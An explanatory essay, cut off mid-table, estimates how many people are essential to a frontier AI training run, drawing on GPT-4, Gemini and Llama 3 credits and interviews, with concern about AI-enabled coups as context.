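# How many people are essential to a single frontier AI training run

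## What a training run involves and what "essential" can mean

A training run is a continuous computation, lasting weeks or months, that turns data and an untrained network into a large AI model. Estimates of how many people a run takes vary widely. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on one generation of its Gemini models, credits thousands of people. Other estimates cover only pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. Sebastian Borgeaud, a pretraining lead on the next generation, said "maybe 150-200" people worked on it day to day in The MAD Podcast's *DeepMind Gemini 3 Lead* (2025), an interview excerpted in TeamDay's *Inside Gemini 3*. Vlad Feinberg, another pretraining lead at the company, recalled in The Peterman Post's *Google DeepMind Pre-Training Lead* that probably five people took turns watching the run behind Gemini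 2.0 Flash. These figures can all be true, because they concern different Gemini models and, mostly, because they count different kinds of involvement.

The number of essential people matters to those who worry about concentrated power. Rulers have always needed people to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* warns that AI could weaken this check by giving a few leaders a workforce loyal only to them. A shorter Forethought post gives the example of AI systems that might develop weapons without any human staff who could alert the public. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a 2026 forum post, argues that AI with strong hacking abilities shrinks the "minimum viable coalition" for political disruption. But a ruler who wants to keep having the best AI systems still needs the people who make them to keep working. The number of specialists this takes,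 whether five or five thousand, affects how much of the check survives.

### The stages of making a model

Most laboratories say little about how they work, but Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) gives a long and frank account of how the company trained an open model called SmolLM3. With 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), SmolLM3 is tiny compared with a frontier model, which is one of the strongest in existence when it is trained. The stages of training are much the same, though, and Feinberg's interview describes some of the differences at the frontier.

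The work starts with data. People collect web pages, code and mathematics, filter out the junk and settle the proportions. Hugging Face mostly chose from public collections that it or others had already built. It had two collections of English web text, totalling 5.1 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and it trained trial models on five blends before settling on an equal mix of the two. It also tried making code a quarter of the data, on other researchers' advice, but this lowered the model's scores in English, so the team cut the share to a tenth. A laboratory can reuse its collections for the next model, but it has to test the blend again, because what suits a small English model may not suit a larger multilingual one.

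Engineers call trials of this kind ablations: short training runs that change one thing and hold the rest fixed. They are needed because intuition is a poor guide. For instance, scientific papers can make a small model worse, even though they look like ideal training material. Hugging Face ran more than a hundred ablations for SmolLM3. Its standard set-up trained a 1-billion-parameter model for about a day and a half on one machine with eight chips. Ablations and debugging together used 161,280 chip-hours, compared with 276,480 for the main run. People have to think up the experiments and decide which are worth running, a skill that Feinberg calls "research taste". A team can skip nearly all of this work by copying a proven recipe, which is the full set of choices (data mix, architecture, settings, software) that engineers need to train a model of a given size.

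Each new frontier pretraining run, Feinberg explains, uses more computation than any the laboratory has done before, so the team must rely on smaller runs to get the full-size one right the first time. He therefore treats a recipe as a function that takes an amount of computation and returns a training routine. Researchers use the recipe to train a series of small models, measure each one's loss (its error in predicting text), and extrapolate to the large run. Feinberg cares less about the exact shape of the curve than about whether the forecast is accurate, since a team with reliable forecasts can compare two recipes without training a large model with each. The method carries over between models, but a substantial change to the recipe requires new measurements.

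A training run depends on software that spreads one network across hundreds or thousands of chips, and teams seldom write it from scratch for each model. Some use a public package such as Megatron-LM, whose core has 93,000 lines of code. The start-up Thinking Machines Lab adapted the much smaller TorchTitan, and Hugging Face wrote its own. Laboratories rebuild parts of their software when it no longer meets their research needs. Feinberg's team has built three or four generations of its system for distillation, in which a large model's outputs help to train a smaller one, and he mentions a rewrite that took about four months.

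Then comes the run itself. Each new base model, meaning a model that has had pretraining but no later training, needs its own run. SmolLM3's took 384 chips and nearly a month. The machines work in lockstep, so a single failure halts them all. Damion Yates of Google DeepMind discusses this problem in The Prodcast's *The One With Damion Yates and Building AI systems*. The people on the run rota therefore take turns watching for dead machines, falling speed and odd jumps in the loss, and making repairs.

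Hugging Face's training run slowed sharply within hours, first because the storage system kept evicting training data, then because of a flaw in the program that feeds data to the chips. A more serious problem appeared after about a trillion tokens, when SmolLM3 was scoring below its predecessor, a model little more than half its size, at the same point in training. The team found that the chips the model was split across had all started from the same random seed. They fixed the fault within a day of noticing the gap and restarted training from the beginning. The run needed people who understood the software in depth for a few days. The rest of the month was fairly quiet and mainly required someone on hand to restart the run.

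A base model only continues text. Post-training turns it into a usable assistant or agent through further training on example answers and through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Each new base model needs its own post-training, although teams can reuse many of the examples and methods. Teams also evaluate the model at every stage, and they can reuse the tests but have to run them again for each new model. Hugging Face caught its random-seed fault through test scores, after the loss curve had looked fine.

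On an internet forum, the software engineer roottwo included work outside these stages in a list of what goes into better models: safety research, product design, legal compliance, buying chips and building data centres. People in any of those jobs can fairly claim a part in the result, though a failed run could recover without most of them.

### Five counts

Someone who asks how many people are essential may have any of five numbers in mind.

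- *Credited contributors* are all those whom a model's report names, whatever they did. Some reports also set apart a higher class of core contributors.
- *People working on the stage day to day* is what Borgeaud was counting. His figure takes in data, model design, infrastructure and evaluation as well as the run.
- *The smallest sufficient team* is the fewest people who could complete the run, given the recipe, software and computers they already have.
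- *Irreplaceable people* are those whose departure, even if everyone else stayed, would stop or seriously delay the run.
- *The blocking group* is the smallest set of people whose joint refusal would stop the run.

The first two numbers describe who took part, while the other three depend on who can do what. Those three can differ from each other even in a tiny team. Suppose a team has ten people and its run needs four kinds of work, and each kind needs only one competent person.

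| Work | Who can do it |
|---|---|
| Data | Ana, Ben, Chen, Dana |
| Training software | Dana, Emil, Farah |
| Computer cluster | Goran, Hana |
| Model settings | Ana, Farah, Ines, Jonas |

Three people can finish this run: Goran on the cluster, Dana on data and software, Ines on the settings. Two cannot, because Goran and Hana know only the cluster and nobody else knows all of the other three jobs. Nobody is irreplaceable, since every job has at least two people who can do it. Yet Goran and Hana can stop the run by refusing together. The smallest sufficient team is three, the number of irreplaceable people is zero, and the blocking group is two. Had Hana never learned the cluster, Goran would be irreplaceable and could block the run alone, while the smallest sufficient team would still be three. (A real minimum would also have to allow for sleep, since machines fail at night.)

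### Repeating a recipe and improving on it

The smallest sufficient team is small partly because, by definition, it already has a recipe. Hugging Face estimates that two or three people with enough computing power could probably pretrain a model like Meta's Llama 3 today. This is an informed guess, not a record of a team that did it. By contrast, dozens of contributors worked for a year on the software, data and other groundwork for BLOOM, the company's first large project and an open counterpart to OpenAI's GPT-3.

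Much of the difference comes from building on earlier work. Meta started Llama 3 from Llama 2, and the Chinese company Moonshot started Kimi K2 from the architecture of DeepSeek-V3, a rival's model. Each inherited fixes for faults that other people had discovered through experience. The two or three people in Hugging Face's estimate would be relying on years of work at many organisations, which the estimate doesn't count.

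A team trying to make a model better than any before it has no finished recipe to copy, so it must run the ablations and forecasts that a copier can skip, and some of its ideas will fail. Hugging Face warns that experiments become a major cost for anyone who aims at the state of the art or lacks a proven recipe. It also suggests adding a few people for each further area, such as images, more languages or post-training. A ruler content with a copy of today's models could therefore get by with far fewer specialists than one who had to stay ahead of rivals.

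### The truck factor, and stopping versus slowing

Software engineers measure a similar problem with the truck factor, or bus factor, which is the number of developers a truck would have to hit before a project stalled. *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (Avelino, Passos and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to estimate it automatically from a project's history. The program scores each developer's authorship of each file. Creating the file adds the most to the score, each later edit adds a little, and other people's edits subtract from it. The program then removes developers one by one, starting with whoever has the most files, until fewer than half of the files have an author left. The number removed is the truck factor. Of 133 popular projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, 65% had a truck factor of one or two. The Linux operating system had the highest, at 57.

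Of the five counts, the blocking group is the closest to this, because both measure how many people must leave together. The result depends heavily on what counts as part of the project. Homebrew, a program for installing software on Apple computers, scored 250 when the researchers included its thousands of installation scripts, and 2 when they left them out. A model's credits can similarly mix central and peripheral work. The scoring program also treats all files as equally important, which would be a bad mistake for a training run. Losing both Goran and Hana would stop the invented team's run, but the program would not detect the problem if cluster software made up only a twentieth of the team's code.

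Code history misses some knowledge. Jabrayilzade and Tüzün (2022), in *Bus Factor In Practice*, surveyed 269 engineers and built a version of the truck factor that also uses code reviews and meetings. This version did slightly better. AI-written code is a harder problem, because when an AI agent writes a module and a person merely approves it, the record can list an author who understands none of it. Wheeler (2026), in *The Substrate Collapse*, therefore argues for rejecting the truck factor outright for such projects, but offers no measurements. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) simulated different degrees of AI involvement in 24 projects. Of the 120 resulting truck factors, 87 changed, and 86 of those fell, by a median of two developers.

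Even a correct truck factor does not settle what counts as "stalled". Avelino and colleagues asked the developers of 62 projects whether losing the people in question would cause serious trouble. Developers of 27 projects disagreed, mostly because others could take over. A follow-up study, *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019), found that 315 of 1,932 projects had lost all their key developers at some point, and that 128 of those (41%) survived because new ones stepped in. A single newcomer was enough in 86% of the projects that survived this way. Survival could still involve a long lull, as one developer in the earlier survey had taken over a project only after problems had gone unresolved for a long time.

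Pauses do more harm to a training run than to a volunteer project, because idle chips cost money by the hour. But more of the work survives when people walk out, because engineers save copies of the partly trained model as they go. A laboratory that finds successors can resume from the last copy, so refusing to work for a week only slows the run. To stop it, people would have to refuse for longer than the laboratory needs to find and train replacements, or for longer than it can wait.

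## GPT-4: what the credits show, and the claim that five to ten people could repeat it

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, when it outscored earlier language models on most standard tests. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size, hardware and training method, for reasons of competition and safety, but it ends with a list of contributors arranged by job. The list is the most detailed that OpenAI has published for a flagship model. In April 2025 Alex Paino, who appears near the top of the list, said that five to ten people could now retrain GPT-4. Readers can use the list to work out which jobs his figure leaves out.

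### Who worked on pretraining

OpenAI's "Pretraining" credits begin with 18 core contributors, each with a job title. Jakub Pachocki was the overall lead. Nikolas Tezak led the execution of the run, Kyle Kosic looked after uptime and stability, and Trevor Cai was in charge of throughput, the speed at which the system processes its data. Mikhail Pavlov led the search for software errors, and Michael Petrov led the search for hardware errors. Phil Tillet led the work on Triton, a programming language for writing fast routines for AI chips. Six lists of names without titles follow, one for each kind of work. The last is headed "training run babysitting", OpenAI's term for the run rota.

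| Heading under "Pretraining" | People named | How many of them also watched the run |
|---|---|---|
| Core contributors | 18 | 15 |
| Compute cluster scaling | 10 | 1 |
| Data | 36 | 9 |
| Distributed training infrastructure | 14 | 14 |
| Hardware correctness | 8 | 8 |
| Optimization and architecture | 15 | 7 |
| Training run babysitting | 24 | 24 |

The middle column adds up to 125, but many names recur, and only 68 different people appear. Of these, 26 are credited only for data, and the other 42 worked on at least one other part. The full list, which also covers images, post-training, evaluation, deployment and other work, has 279 OpenAI names, counting each person once and merging different spellings of the same name. About a quarter of them had some part in pretraining, and fewer than one in ten watched the run.

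A fairly small group did several jobs each. Of the 68 people credited for pretraining, 42 have one credit each, and the other 26 share the remaining 83. The core contributors have 63 of the 125 credits. Shantanu Jain and Qiming Yuan have five each, as core contributors and for work on data, training software, hardware checks and the rota.

Everyone credited with the distributed training software was also on the rota for watching the run, and so was everyone credited with checking the hardware. This makes sense if the people who can repair a run are mostly those who built the system it runs on. Hugging Face had a similar experience with SmolLM3, whose worst fault lay deep in the training software. But eight of the cluster group's ten members have no other pretraining credit, and only Mateusz Litwin was also on the rota, so the group was probably a separate team that delivered a working cluster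 to the others.

GPT-4 also needed other training runs, and mostly different people looked after them. The vision section has its own babysitting list of nine people, five of them new. The reinforcement learning section credits 12 people with "flagship training runs", and nine of them appear nowhere under "Pretraining". In total, 38 people helped to watch or carry out at least one of these runs, and only Kosic is on all three lists. A team that could pretrain GPT-4 would therefore have needed more people, or time to learn, before it could turn the base model into an assistant.

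### How much a credit tells

The list doesn't show how long anyone worked. One person on the rota may have covered a single night for a colleague, while another worked on the run for months. OpenAI also doesn't explain who qualified for a credit, though someone evidently considered the question, since David Farhi is credited with "authorship & credit attribution". Three of the company's leaders, Sam Altman, Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever, appear under "additional contributions" with no role listed. There are 14 names under communications, as many as under distributed training infrastructure. In the acknowledgements, OpenAI thanks the rest of its staff, including executive assistants and recruiters, and says that everyone at the company contributed.

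Even the pretraining lists mix different kinds of work. Che Chang and Sheila Dunning appear under both "Data" and "Legal". OpenAI trained GPT-4 partly on data licensed from other companies, so Chang and Dunning may well have worked on the contracts. Such work can be necessary even if the people who did it aren't needed once the run has started.

Some of the job titles suggest who could stand in for whom. Szymon Sidor was Pachocki's deputy on optimization, Paino was Nick Ryder's deputy on architecture and data, and two people shared the job of making the infrastructure easy to use. The other jobs had one named lead each, but those leads were not necessarily irreplaceable. For example, Petrov led on hardware correctness, but seven colleagues are also credited for it, and any of them might have been able to take over.

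A credit for part of a job doesn't show that the person could do the whole job alone. If it did, three people would be enough to cover all six kinds of work: Yuan for data, training software, hardware and the rota, plus anyone from the cluster list and anyone from the optimization list. But GPT-4 took far more work than three people could have done.

The counts are more useful as upper limits. Among OpenAI's staff, at most 68 people did pretraining work that the company thought worth crediting, and at most 24 took a turn watching the run. (The credits thank Microsoft's engineers, who supported the computers, as a group without naming them.) The number of people who were needed could be much lower than either number.

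### What GPT-4.5 took

Paino made his claim in an OpenAI podcast about GPT-4.5, a later and larger model. Altman, the chief executive, interviewed three people who worked on the model. Paino had led the machine-learning side of pretraining, Amin Tootoonchian was the chief system architect, and Daniel Selsam was a researcher particularly interested in how efficiently models learn from data. All three also have pretraining credits on GPT-4.

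GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, about six weeks before the podcast. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* presents it as the company's largest chat model up to then, and Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* puts its pretraining cost at around $200 million. The team wanted a tenfold jump over GPT-4. According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, machine-made notes with quotations from the podcast, the project began about two years earlier, when OpenAI knew a big new cluster was coming. The team prepared for roughly a year before the run. They did several very large trial runs and checked that each proposed improvement still helped as models grew. Six to nine months before the launch, the machine-learning and systems groups began designing the model and the computer system together so that each would suit the other.

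OpenAI could not train GPT-4.5 with the software it had used for GPT-4. *GPT 4.5*, a page on Glenn Lockwood's website with annotated excerpts from the podcast, quotes Tootoonchian on the reasons. No single cluster had enough chips, so OpenAI had to spread the run over several, and it had to change how the system kept track of the model's state. Even with these changes, the team could barely keep up with the operation. For another tenfold jump, Tootoonchian wanted a system that could tolerate more faults by itself, which would reduce the burden on the people running it.

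The team started the run with known problems unsolved, because waiting for a perfect system would have delayed it too long. New hardware fails often at first, and the engineers had to learn how it behaved during the run. At one point the status tracker showed a finishing date about two years away. Fixes brought that date much closer, and Deciphr AI quotes one of the guests as saying that some mid-run changes helped more than anyone had expected.

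Once the run was going, much of the daily work was watching loss curves, which took judgement because the signals were noisy. In the excerpts on *GPT 4.5*, one guest guesses that about half of the signs that looked really bad turned out to be harmless. The team had built tools to help tell a broken chip from corrupted data or a mistake in the code, but people still had to decide whether to worry.

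One fault was particularly hard to find. The run was crashing once every hundred or thousand steps (a step is one update to the network). This was rare enough to ignore, but the team refused to, as a matter of discipline. Several other problems with seemingly unrelated symptoms were open at the time. The engineers voted on the most likely cause, and the correct explanation got the fewest votes.

OpenAI writes most of the routines for its chips in Triton, but for operations that hardly affect speed it falls back on PyTorch, a public software library. An engineer reading through the code noticed that the run was using a path through PyTorch that most users would never touch. The bug was there, in a function that simply adds up numbers. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* identifies it as torch.sum. Fixing it cured the crashes and the seemingly unrelated problems as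 well. (Weights & Biases describes the result as silent errors, but the speakers' own words, as excerpted, are about crashes.)

One engineer found the bug, but nobody could have known beforehand who it would be, and the team's collective guess about the cause was wrong. A group attempting something new needs enough people that someone has time to pursue an unpopular theory while others keep the run going. Anyone who later reuses the software already has the fix.

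### The five-to-ten claim

Altman asked his guests what it would take to make GPT-4 again. Paino answered that it would probably need only five to ten people, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"*, which draws on a Business Insider story. Paino cited GPT-4o, released in 2024, as a precedent. He said it was a GPT-4-calibre model that OpenAI had trained using a lot of what came out of the GPT-4.5 research programme, and that doing that run "actually took a much smaller number of people". Selsam added that knowing that somebody else has done something makes it immensely easier to do, and called this knowledge "a huge cheat code".

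Altman also said that a model had taken hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort, but accounts differ on which model he meant. Windows Central applies the remark to GPT-4, while Deciphr AI quotes the sentence with "GPT-4.5" at the end. Deciphr AI is more likely to be right, because its quotation includes the model's name and Windows Central's breaks off before it. If he meant GPT-4.5, the hundreds of people were making the largest model OpenAI had ever attempted, whereas the estimate of five to ten is for repeating a model that was already two years old.

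GPT-4's own credits allow a fairer comparison. Suppose that a team wants to repeat GPT-4 and already has the data, a working cluster and the model's design. It can do without many of the 68 people in the pretraining credits:

- Without the 26 people credited only for data, and the manager of the dataset team, 41 remain.
- Without the eight credited only for the cluster, and the supercomputing lead, 32 remain.
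- Without the seven credited only for optimization and architecture, and the manager of the optimization team, 24 remain.

Those 24 are exactly the people who watched the run. So reusing what others have made accounts for more than two-thirds of the drop from 68 to Paino's figure. Better software and greater experience need to account only for the rest, from 24 to five or ten. Even that gap may be smaller than it looks, because the 24 include everyone who took a turn, and far fewer may have been on duty in any given week.

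Five is close to the minimum if someone must always be watching. A week has 168 hours, so five people covering it alone would each spend about 34 hours on watch and have little time left to repair anything difficult. Ten people would each watch for about 17 hours, which is comfortable. Good alarms would let people sleep through quiet nights and make five more realistic. Feinberg recalls that Google DeepMind's rota for Gemini 2.0 Flash had about that many people, so Paino's range is plausible for the run itself.

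Another reason to believe that a repeat would need less expertise is that the team would know the result in advance. OpenAI, like Feinberg's team, forecast the large run from small ones. It used the formula L(C) = aCᵇ + c, where L is the loss, C is the amount of computation, and c is the error that would remain however much computation one added. The small models used to fix a, b and c took at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. The forecast of the final loss was accurate, but it required software and training methods that behaved predictably at every size. A team repeating the run could also compare its loss curve with the original, which would settle many false alarms of the kind that troubled the GPT-4.5 team.

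GPT-4o is the best evidence for the claim because OpenAI actually trained it, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears. Paino said only that the run took "a much smaller number" of people. His figure of five to ten was an estimate for a hypothetical repeat of GPT-4. GPT-4o's credits don't help identify who did the run either. *GPT-4o System Card* (Hurst, Lerer and colleagues, 2024) names more than fifty core contributors whose first names start with A, B, C or D, including Paino and Tootoonchian, and gives no role for most of them. "Core" covers far more people here than in GPT-4's pretraining credits. The list also has separate leads for audio pretraining, audio post-training and visual perception, so many others worked on the finished product even if only a handful ran the text model's training.

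Paino's small team would start with OpenAI's training software, including several years of fixes like the one for torch.sum, along with data that others had gathered and cleaned and a cluster that others kept running. Its members would presumably have done this before, since Altman was putting the question to the company's own specialists. Windows Central reported the claim under a heading about building GPT-4 "from scratch", which is nearly the opposite of what Paino's team would be doing. We can infer almost nothing from his estimate about how the same number of able engineers would do without access to any of this.

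Paino gave an insider's estimate of the smallest team that could repeat the training of an old model, so it deserves some weight. It is little help in identifying irreplaceable people, and it suggests that more people would have to refuse to block a run. If any five of the 24 people on GPT-4's rota could have repeated the run, 20 would have had to refuse to prevent it. If the job took ten, 15 refusals would have been enough. Both figures assume that the 24 were interchangeable, which is doubtful given their job titles. If only the eight people in the hardware group could do the hardware checks, and no one else could learn in time, those eight could have prevented a repeat by all refusing.

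### After the podcast

OpenAI does not seem to have given a headcount for its pretraining team since then. The closest figure comes from an interview with Mark Chen, the chief research officer, in Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025). Chen says the research organisation has about 500 people working on some 300 projects, which he and Pachocki rank every month or two. That averages fewer than two people per project if nobody works on more than one, so either many projects are tiny or people divide their time. For the whole company, Palazzolo's *OpenAI*, an organisation chart last updated in July 2026, gives roughly 4,500 employees.

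Chen also said he and Pachocki had spent the previous half-year strengthening pretraining and building "a really superstar team" around it. He didn't say how big the team was. He spoke a few days after Google released Gemini 3, whose gains came largely from better pretraining. Around the same time, Palazzolo's *Why OpenAI Should Worry About Google's Pretraining Prowess* described pretraining as an area where OpenAI had recently struggled. Chen said OpenAI already had internal models as good as Gemini 3. Even so, about half a year after Paino said ten people could repeat GPT-4, OpenAI's research staff of 500 was working hard to keep its base models competitive.

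Much of the difference comes from the search for something better. Chen told Core Memory that OpenAI uses more computing power for exploration than for training the models it releases. His comparison covers all of OpenAI's research, so the split may differ for pretraining alone. A team that only wants to reproduce GPT-4 needs hardly any of this exploration.

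## Gemini: thousands of authors, about two hundred in pretraining, five on the rota

Google has not published job-by-job credits like OpenAI's for GPT-4. Estimates of how many people it takes to train a Gemini model therefore rely on two long author lists, from 2023 and 2025, and on interviews with two of Google's pretraining leads, Sebastian Borgeaud and Vlad Feinberg.

### Who gets credit for Gemini

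*Gemini* (2023) is Google's report on the first Gemini models. The revised version lists roughly 1,350 names, which Google sorts into classes.

| Class | What Google means by it | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Leads for the Gemini models | Responsible for a sub-team throughout the project | 34 |
| Leads for the Gemini app | The same, for the chatbot built on the models | 44 |
| Core contributors | Had a significant impact throughout the project | about 710 |
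| Contributors | Were partly involved | about 550 |
| Programme leads and overall leads | Directed the organisation or the technical work | 11 |

More than half of the people on Google's list are core contributors, so the label doesn't help much to identify who was hard to do without. OpenAI named only 18 core contributors to GPT-4's pretraining. Google's core contributors come from the whole project, including the app, and Google doesn't list their jobs.

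The 34 people who led work on the models have job titles. Seventeen were in charge of text, images, audio, data, infrastructure or the shared codebase, all of which feed into pretraining. The other 17 led areas such as fine-tuning, safety, evaluation, product and operations. Borgeaud was a co-lead for text, and Feinberg was a core contributor.

The app had more leads than the models did, and they worked on factual accuracy, languages, coding and serving (running the finished model for users). Google's *In our latest podcast, hear how the “Smoke Jumpers” team brings Gemini* (2026) announces an interview with one of the serving leads, Emanuel Taropa, about the team that handles the company's most difficult AI launches. A training run could finish without work like this, although billions of people could not use Gemini without it.

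The contributor list omits some people whose work the run did need. Google thanks 12 teams without naming their members. These include the engineers who keep Google's machine-learning systems running and the teams behind JAX and XLA, which are software for writing AI programs and translating them into instructions for chips. Several of JAX's authors are listed as contributors, but nobody outside Google can tell how many of their colleagues were left out.

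### Why the list grew

*Gemini 2.5*, the 2025 report, lists everyone in random order in a single class, "Contributors". Google says there are over 3,000 of them, including researchers, engineers and operations staff. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is somewhere in the middle with no title, as are Borgeaud and Feinberg.

Google doesn't explain why the list more than doubled, but it now seems to credit nearly everyone at the company whom it would once have thanked. In 2023 it thanked about 170 colleagues by name, as well as the 12 teams. At least 40 of those 170 are listed as contributors in 2025, including Raia Hadsell, Zoubin Ghahramani and Josh Woodward. In 2025 Google thanks only one person by name, Joel Zhang, an independent developer who had Gemini play Pokémon.

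That can't explain the whole increase. The 170 people are only a tenth of it, though the unnamed members of the 12 teams could account for more. The work had also expanded. The 2025 report covers four models from two generations, and by then Google was putting Gemini into Search and many of its other products, each with its own engineers and testers. Perhaps pretraining took more people too, but the list doesn't include roles, so we can't tell.

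### Borgeaud's 150 to 200

In December 2025, Borgeaud discussed the next generation, Gemini 3, on The MAD Podcast. He estimated that 150 to 200 people worked on pretraining alone, including infrastructure staff. TeamDay published excerpts under a headline about 200 researchers building frontier AI. In that headline, TeamDay used the top of his range, counted infrastructure staff as researchers and left out that he meant only pretraining. Post-training, safety and the products need additional people.

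If Gemini 3 had about as many contributors as the previous generation, only one in 15 or 20 of them worked on pretraining on a normal day. In OpenAI's credits for GPT-4, the share was about a quarter. The gap is partly due to how freely Google gives credit. Google's pretraining team was still larger than OpenAI's. Borgeaud estimated that about 200 people were working on pretraining at one time, while OpenAI's 68 pretraining credits covered everyone who had helped over the whole project.

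Borgeaud called coordinating them "actually quite complicated". A team of this size has far more ideas than it can use, and the ones it adopts have to work together in one recipe. A change that improves the model on its own may be hard to combine with someone else's, or may make the training software harder for everyone to understand. He therefore thinks of the team as having "a certain budget of complexity" and a limit on how much research risk it can take. The team often chooses a slightly weaker version of an idea over the best-performing one because it is simpler. According to TeamDay's summary, he cares more about everyone making progress than about a few people racing ahead.

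A good researcher on such a team has to be, in his words, "allergic to complexity". The podcast's heading for this part of the conversation is "integrate or slow everyone down". More people bring more ideas, but also more changes that somebody has to reconcile, so a team of 200 won't improve a model forty times as fast as a team of five.

Most of the 200 are not watching the main run either. Borgeaud described much of the daily work as running and monitoring experiments, analysing data and collecting results. These experiments are part of the search for a better recipe. He thought the interesting part was forming hypotheses and designing experiments, and he expected AI agents to speed up the rest over the following year.

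### Feinberg's five

Feinberg's team is responsible for Flash and Flash-Lite, the smaller and faster Gemini models, which Google uses in Search and elsewhere. He told The Peterman Post that training Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was bigger than any previous Flash model, meant "40 days of grueling work for a really, really small team". He thought there were probably five people on the rota. They worked in shifts split between Paris and Mountain View, handing the job over day by day.

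Paris is nine hours ahead of California, so twelve-hour shifts starting at 9 a.m. in Paris and noon in Mountain View cover the whole day without anyone working past midnight. If three people were in one office and two in the other, with one person on watch at a time, the three would each have worked 28 hours a week and the two 42. Feinberg doesn't say how the five were divided. The shifts can't have gone this smoothly, because he says nobody slept much during those 40 days.

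They had to keep the job running, which took a lot of attention at the time. They checked that training was stable and tuned the data iterators, the programs that feed text to the chips, because chips waiting for data waste money. Sometimes part of the data was missing, or the index used to locate it was wrong, and someone had to write a fix quickly. Hugging Face had similar trouble with SmolLM3.

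A site reliability engineer does this sort of work for a website. But Feinberg says that the people who design the recipes must do it too, and that "you can't separate those two roles". OpenAI's credits for GPT-4 showed a similar overlap. Five operators who knew how to restart a job but had never worked on the model probably could not have done this work.

The result was a strong model, though not the largest Google could make. Feinberg recalls that a version with extra training in reasoning ranked far above DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released around the same time, on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. The people who did the post-training deserve some of the credit for that ranking.

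An online claim that five people can do Gemini pretraining looks like a garbled version of this story. Feinberg was talking about the people who looked after a single run of one model from the smaller line, once it had started. Five people working for 40 days comes to 200 person-days, and a pretraining team of the size Borgeaud describes does that much work in about a day.

### What came before the 40 days

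The biggest decision about Gemini 2.0 Flash was whether to make it a mixture-of-experts model. An ordinary, "dense" network uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts network contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them, so it can hold far more parameters without much more computation per token. Google's researchers had known about the design for years but had kept the previous Flash model dense because Search needed quick answers.

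Speed was a problem because of memory. The experts together are too big for one chip, so engineers have to spread them over several. A token on one chip may then need an expert on another, and this can happen at layer after layer. The more chips there are, the longer the traffic between them delays the answer.

Geng Yan, who worked for Feinberg, found a way round this with Rahul Arya and some colleagues in Israel. They proposed dividing the network by layer instead, an old technique called pipelining. The first chip runs layer one on the first thousand tokens of a user's request and passes the results to the second chip, which runs layer two while the first chip starts on the next thousand tokens. All the experts in a layer can stay on one chip or a small group of chips, and the chips send the remaining traffic while they compute.

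Feinberg had himself once tried pipelining on dense models and given it up because it made no difference, but it made a large difference with a mixture of experts. Other people at Google still worried that the model would be too slow, so he had to run a technical review to settle the question before training could begin.

All of this was about how fast the finished model would answer, but it determined what the team trained. The figure of five excludes the people who worked it out, and those who argued against it and had to be convinced, unless they were also on the rota.

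Distillation took years of preparation too. The large model that acts as teacher to the small one has to process trillions of tokens, which Feinberg says costs millions of dollars. Engineers then need somewhere to store its output and a way for training jobs in several data centres to read it. His team has redesigned this system several times, whenever its research outgrew the software, and he doubts that Gemini 3 Flash would have turned out so well otherwise. Since Gemini 3 Flash came later, some of the redesigns must have followed the 2.0 run. But Google also used distillation for its earlier Flash models, and every teacher was a large model that other people had pretrained.

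The five also relied on work by people outside Feinberg's team. They used chips that Google designs, in data centres that others kept running. Many of the ideas were already years old. *Gemini 2.5* cites papers by Google researchers on distillation from 2015 and on mixture-of-experts networks from 2017, and a 2022 paper on Pathways, the company's software for running one program across many chips.

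### How the figures match the five counts

The author lists include all credited contributors, while Borgeaud estimates how many people work on pretraining day to day. Feinberg's figure is the number of people on the rota for the run. It doesn't exactly match any of the five counts, but it is closest to the smallest sufficient team, because the recipe, software and computers were already in place when those five people started. If they did all the monitoring and repairs themselves, five people were enough to complete that run, and perhaps four would have been.

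This is better evidence than OpenAI's estimate that five to ten people could retrain GPT-4, because the run took place and produced a new model, larger than its predecessors and with a different design. A very small group can apparently carry out even a first attempt once the design is settled. It is less clear whether five people would be enough for Google's largest models, since those runs use more chips and more can go wrong.

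No one asked either lead who could have stood in for whom, so the number of irreplaceable people and the size of the blocking group remain unknown. The blocking group was probably larger than five. Google expects its pretraining researchers to look after runs as well as design them, so if the whole rota had refused to work, colleagues could have taken over after a delay. Geng Yan may have been much harder to replace while the team was still deciding what to build. Once the pipelining worked, his colleagues could use it without him.

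## Llama 3: how automatic recovery reduced the work of watching a run

Feinberg's colleagues at Google hardly slept for 40 days because they had to keep their run going themselves. Meta's staff had less to do when training Llama 3, an open model whose largest version has 405 billion parameters, because software did most of the repairs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report, describes a run on 16,384 chips. The run broke down nearly eight times a day but needed serious attention from people only three times in 54 days.

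### Credit by time worked

Meta sorts Llama 3's contributors by how long they worked on it. Core contributors worked for "at least 2/3rd of the runtime of the project", and the others for at least a fifth. The November 2024 revision has 236 core contributors and 321 others, two of whom Meta lists twice. In the acknowledgements, Meta also thanks nine leaders, including Mark Zuckerberg, and 180 people who gave other help. Because a few names recur, the total is roughly 740 people.

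This rule is clearer than Google's "significant impact", but it measures time rather than how essential someone was. An engineer who spent two weeks finding a fault that would have ruined the run could appear among the 180 at best. Meta cites a talk by Robin Battey and Sumit Gupta on the storage system for Llama's training, and work by Benjamin Leonhardi and a colleague on automated maintenance. The run depended on both, yet Battey, Gupta and Leonhardi are all in the lower class. Meta doesn't give anyone's job, and the lists also cover post-training, safety and experiments with images, video and speech, so we can't use them to work out how many people looked after the run.

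### 466 interruptions in 54 days

During 54 days of pretraining the largest Llama 3 model, Meta counted 466 interruptions. Of these, 47 were planned, either for automated maintenance or so that operators could change the configuration or the data, and the other 419 were unexpected.

| Cause | Unexpected interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
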